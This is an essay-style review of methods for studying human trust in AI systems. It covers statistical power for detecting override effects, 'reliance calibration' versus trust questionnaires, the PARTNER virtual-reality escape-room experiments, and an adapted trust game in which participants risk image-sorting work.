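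Showing that the override has no effect on trust takes more participants than showing that reliability has an effect. If trust scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, a study with about 130 participants has an 80% chance of detecting a half-point effect of reliability. It would need about 380 to have the same chance of showing that the override's effect is smaller than 0.3 points in either direction. With only 130, a statistically nonsignificant effect of the override would be weak evidence that control doesn't influence the scores.

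### Calibrating reliance instead of trust

Greenberg and Marble suggest replacing trust calibration with *reliance calibration*, which compares the reliability a person perceives in a machine with the reliability the machine has demonstrated. People may base their trust on one quality, such as the good intentions of a machine's makers, while the machine deserves it for another, such as accuracy. It is then unclear what should match what when calibrating trust.

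The two quantities are simple to compare because they can have the same unit. If a packer expects the AI to choose the right item for 90 boxes out of 100, and it does so for 96, she underestimates it by 6 percentage points. Neither figure needs to take her stop button into account. The manager can show her the records, and if she then expects 96, her estimate is calibrated.

The confusion can return, however, if either figure takes into account packers' corrections of the AI's errors. Both figures should describe the AI's choices before anyone checks them.

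A single figure can also be right on average but wrong for an important kind of task. Suppose the AI chooses correctly for 99% of ordinary boxes but only 80% of boxes with medicines, which make up a tenth of the total. Its overall reliability is about 97%. A packer who expects 97% for both kinds would seem perfectly calibrated but would badly overestimate the AI on medicines. Greenberg and Marble stress that trust depends on context, so researchers should compare expected and actual reliability separately for each important kind of task.

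The name "reliance calibration" is slightly misleading because it measures a belief rather than reliance itself, so a safety manager would still need to record how often people check the AI's choices.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) uses more confusing terms. It calls the user's belief "perceived trust" and the system's performance "demonstrated trust", although performance is a property of the machine. It also warns that perceived trust can be an inaccurate measure, because users may misjudge the system. But a questionnaire is accurate if it correctly records a mistaken opinion, and researchers need that record to find out that the opinion is mistaken. "Perceived reliability" and "demonstrated reliability" would distinguish the user's opinion from the system's performance more clearly.

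The proposal's greatest drawback is that it leaves out willingness to be vulnerable, which Greenberg and Marble consider essential to trust. Two packers may both expect the arm to make one dangerous movement in 10,000, while only one of them is willing to reach into the box. Reliance calibration would not distinguish between them. Greenberg and Marble accept that their proposal misses parts of the relationship between people and machines, but prefer it to making claims that science can't yet support.

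They also argue that trust can diverge from reliability. In their view, a machine that works 999 times out of 1,000 may lose people's trust quickly when it fails, because people abandon a learned response sooner if it was rewarded every time before the rewards stopped. Explaining when and why a machine will fail could therefore produce more trust than making it almost perfect. The comparison with learning is doubtful, because the machine presumably works again on the next attempt, whereas in the learning experiments the reward stops for good. But if they are right that explanations increase trust, measuring only perceived reliability would miss that increase.

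Reliance calibration is a good replacement for trust questionnaires when the researcher wants to know whether people judge an AI's performance correctly, but it can't show whether having a stop button changes what they are willing to risk.

### Creating vulnerability safely

Measuring that willingness requires participants who have something to lose. *Platforms for Assessing Relationships* (2021), a chapter by Marble and colleagues, points out that exposing people to danger from an AI's decisions merely for research is hard to justify. Their solution is PARTNER, the virtual-reality escape room in which a person and a teammate depend on each other.

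*ESCAPE with PARTNER* (Marble, Greenberg and colleagues, 2020) describes a puzzle that creates this dependence. One player jumps between high platforms, which stay in place only while the other player stands on a lever as deadly "acid" slowly fills the floor around it. The second player can jump to safety at any time, but the first player might then fall. The fall is simulated and hurts nobody, though it is mildly unpleasant.

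The 28 participants in the first experiment were staff at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory who liked video games. Each solved two puzzles with a human teammate and two with a software "bot". The players couldn't talk or write to each other, and participants were poor at telling which teammate was which. Before the first puzzle, half wanted to play with the bot and half with the human. After two puzzles, roughly 68% wanted a human for the next one, and at the end roughly 90% wanted a human for an imaginary tiebreaker.

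Marble and colleagues conclude that capability isn't enough to create trust, because participants came to prefer the human even though the bot performed as well. The evidence doesn't quite support this, because participants rated the performance of teammates they *believed* to be human at 4.8 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.14 for those they believed to be bots. They may have preferred a human simply because they thought humans played better.

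On the two easier puzzles, however, participants scored higher when they believed they were playing with a bot. They may therefore have underestimated the bot, the kind of mistake that reliance calibration is meant to find. Choosing a teammate for a tiebreaker that never takes place is also a weak test of willingness to be vulnerable, because the choice has no consequences. Marble and colleagues call the data preliminary, partly because only one participant escaped from the third puzzle.

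The experiment varied who the teammate was and who participants thought it was, but not how much control participants had. Only the research team could override the bot, by nudging it when its script didn't fit the situation. PARTNER therefore hasn't yet shown how control affects trust, though it could be a good place to test this.

For example, half of the participants could have a button that locks the platforms in place even if the bot leaves the lever. The bot could leave the lever once in 20 jumps for some participants and once in four for others. Participants should also have a slow but safe route to the exit, so that those who jump do so by choice. After several jumps, the researchers would remove the button and see who still jumped. A participant who jumped only with the button was probably relying on it, while one who kept jumping without it was willing to be vulnerable to the bot.

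Virtual reality also has limits. Participants know that the acid isn't real, and people used to falling off platforms in video games may hardly mind a virtual fall. Researchers also have to exclude people who get dizzy, who might be the ones most affected by a fall. The results may therefore apply poorly to a packer who could break her hand.

A cheaper method is to make people risk some extra work. In the TAS Library's *Adapted trust game*, participants have to sort a set of images after the game, and each point they hold at the end saves them one image. They begin with 10 points and can give some to an artificial assistant. The points they give are tripled, and the assistant decides how many to return. A person who gives away all 10 could gain points or have to sort the whole set, so the possible loss is real, though small.

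Adding an override to this game would change how much participants risk when they give. If some participants could always take back half of their gift, one who gave 10 points would risk only 5, the same as a participant without the override who gave 5. The average gift could double without anyone becoming willing to lose more points to the assistant. The researcher should compare the points at risk rather than the points given, or have everyone play a final round in which no gift can be taken back.
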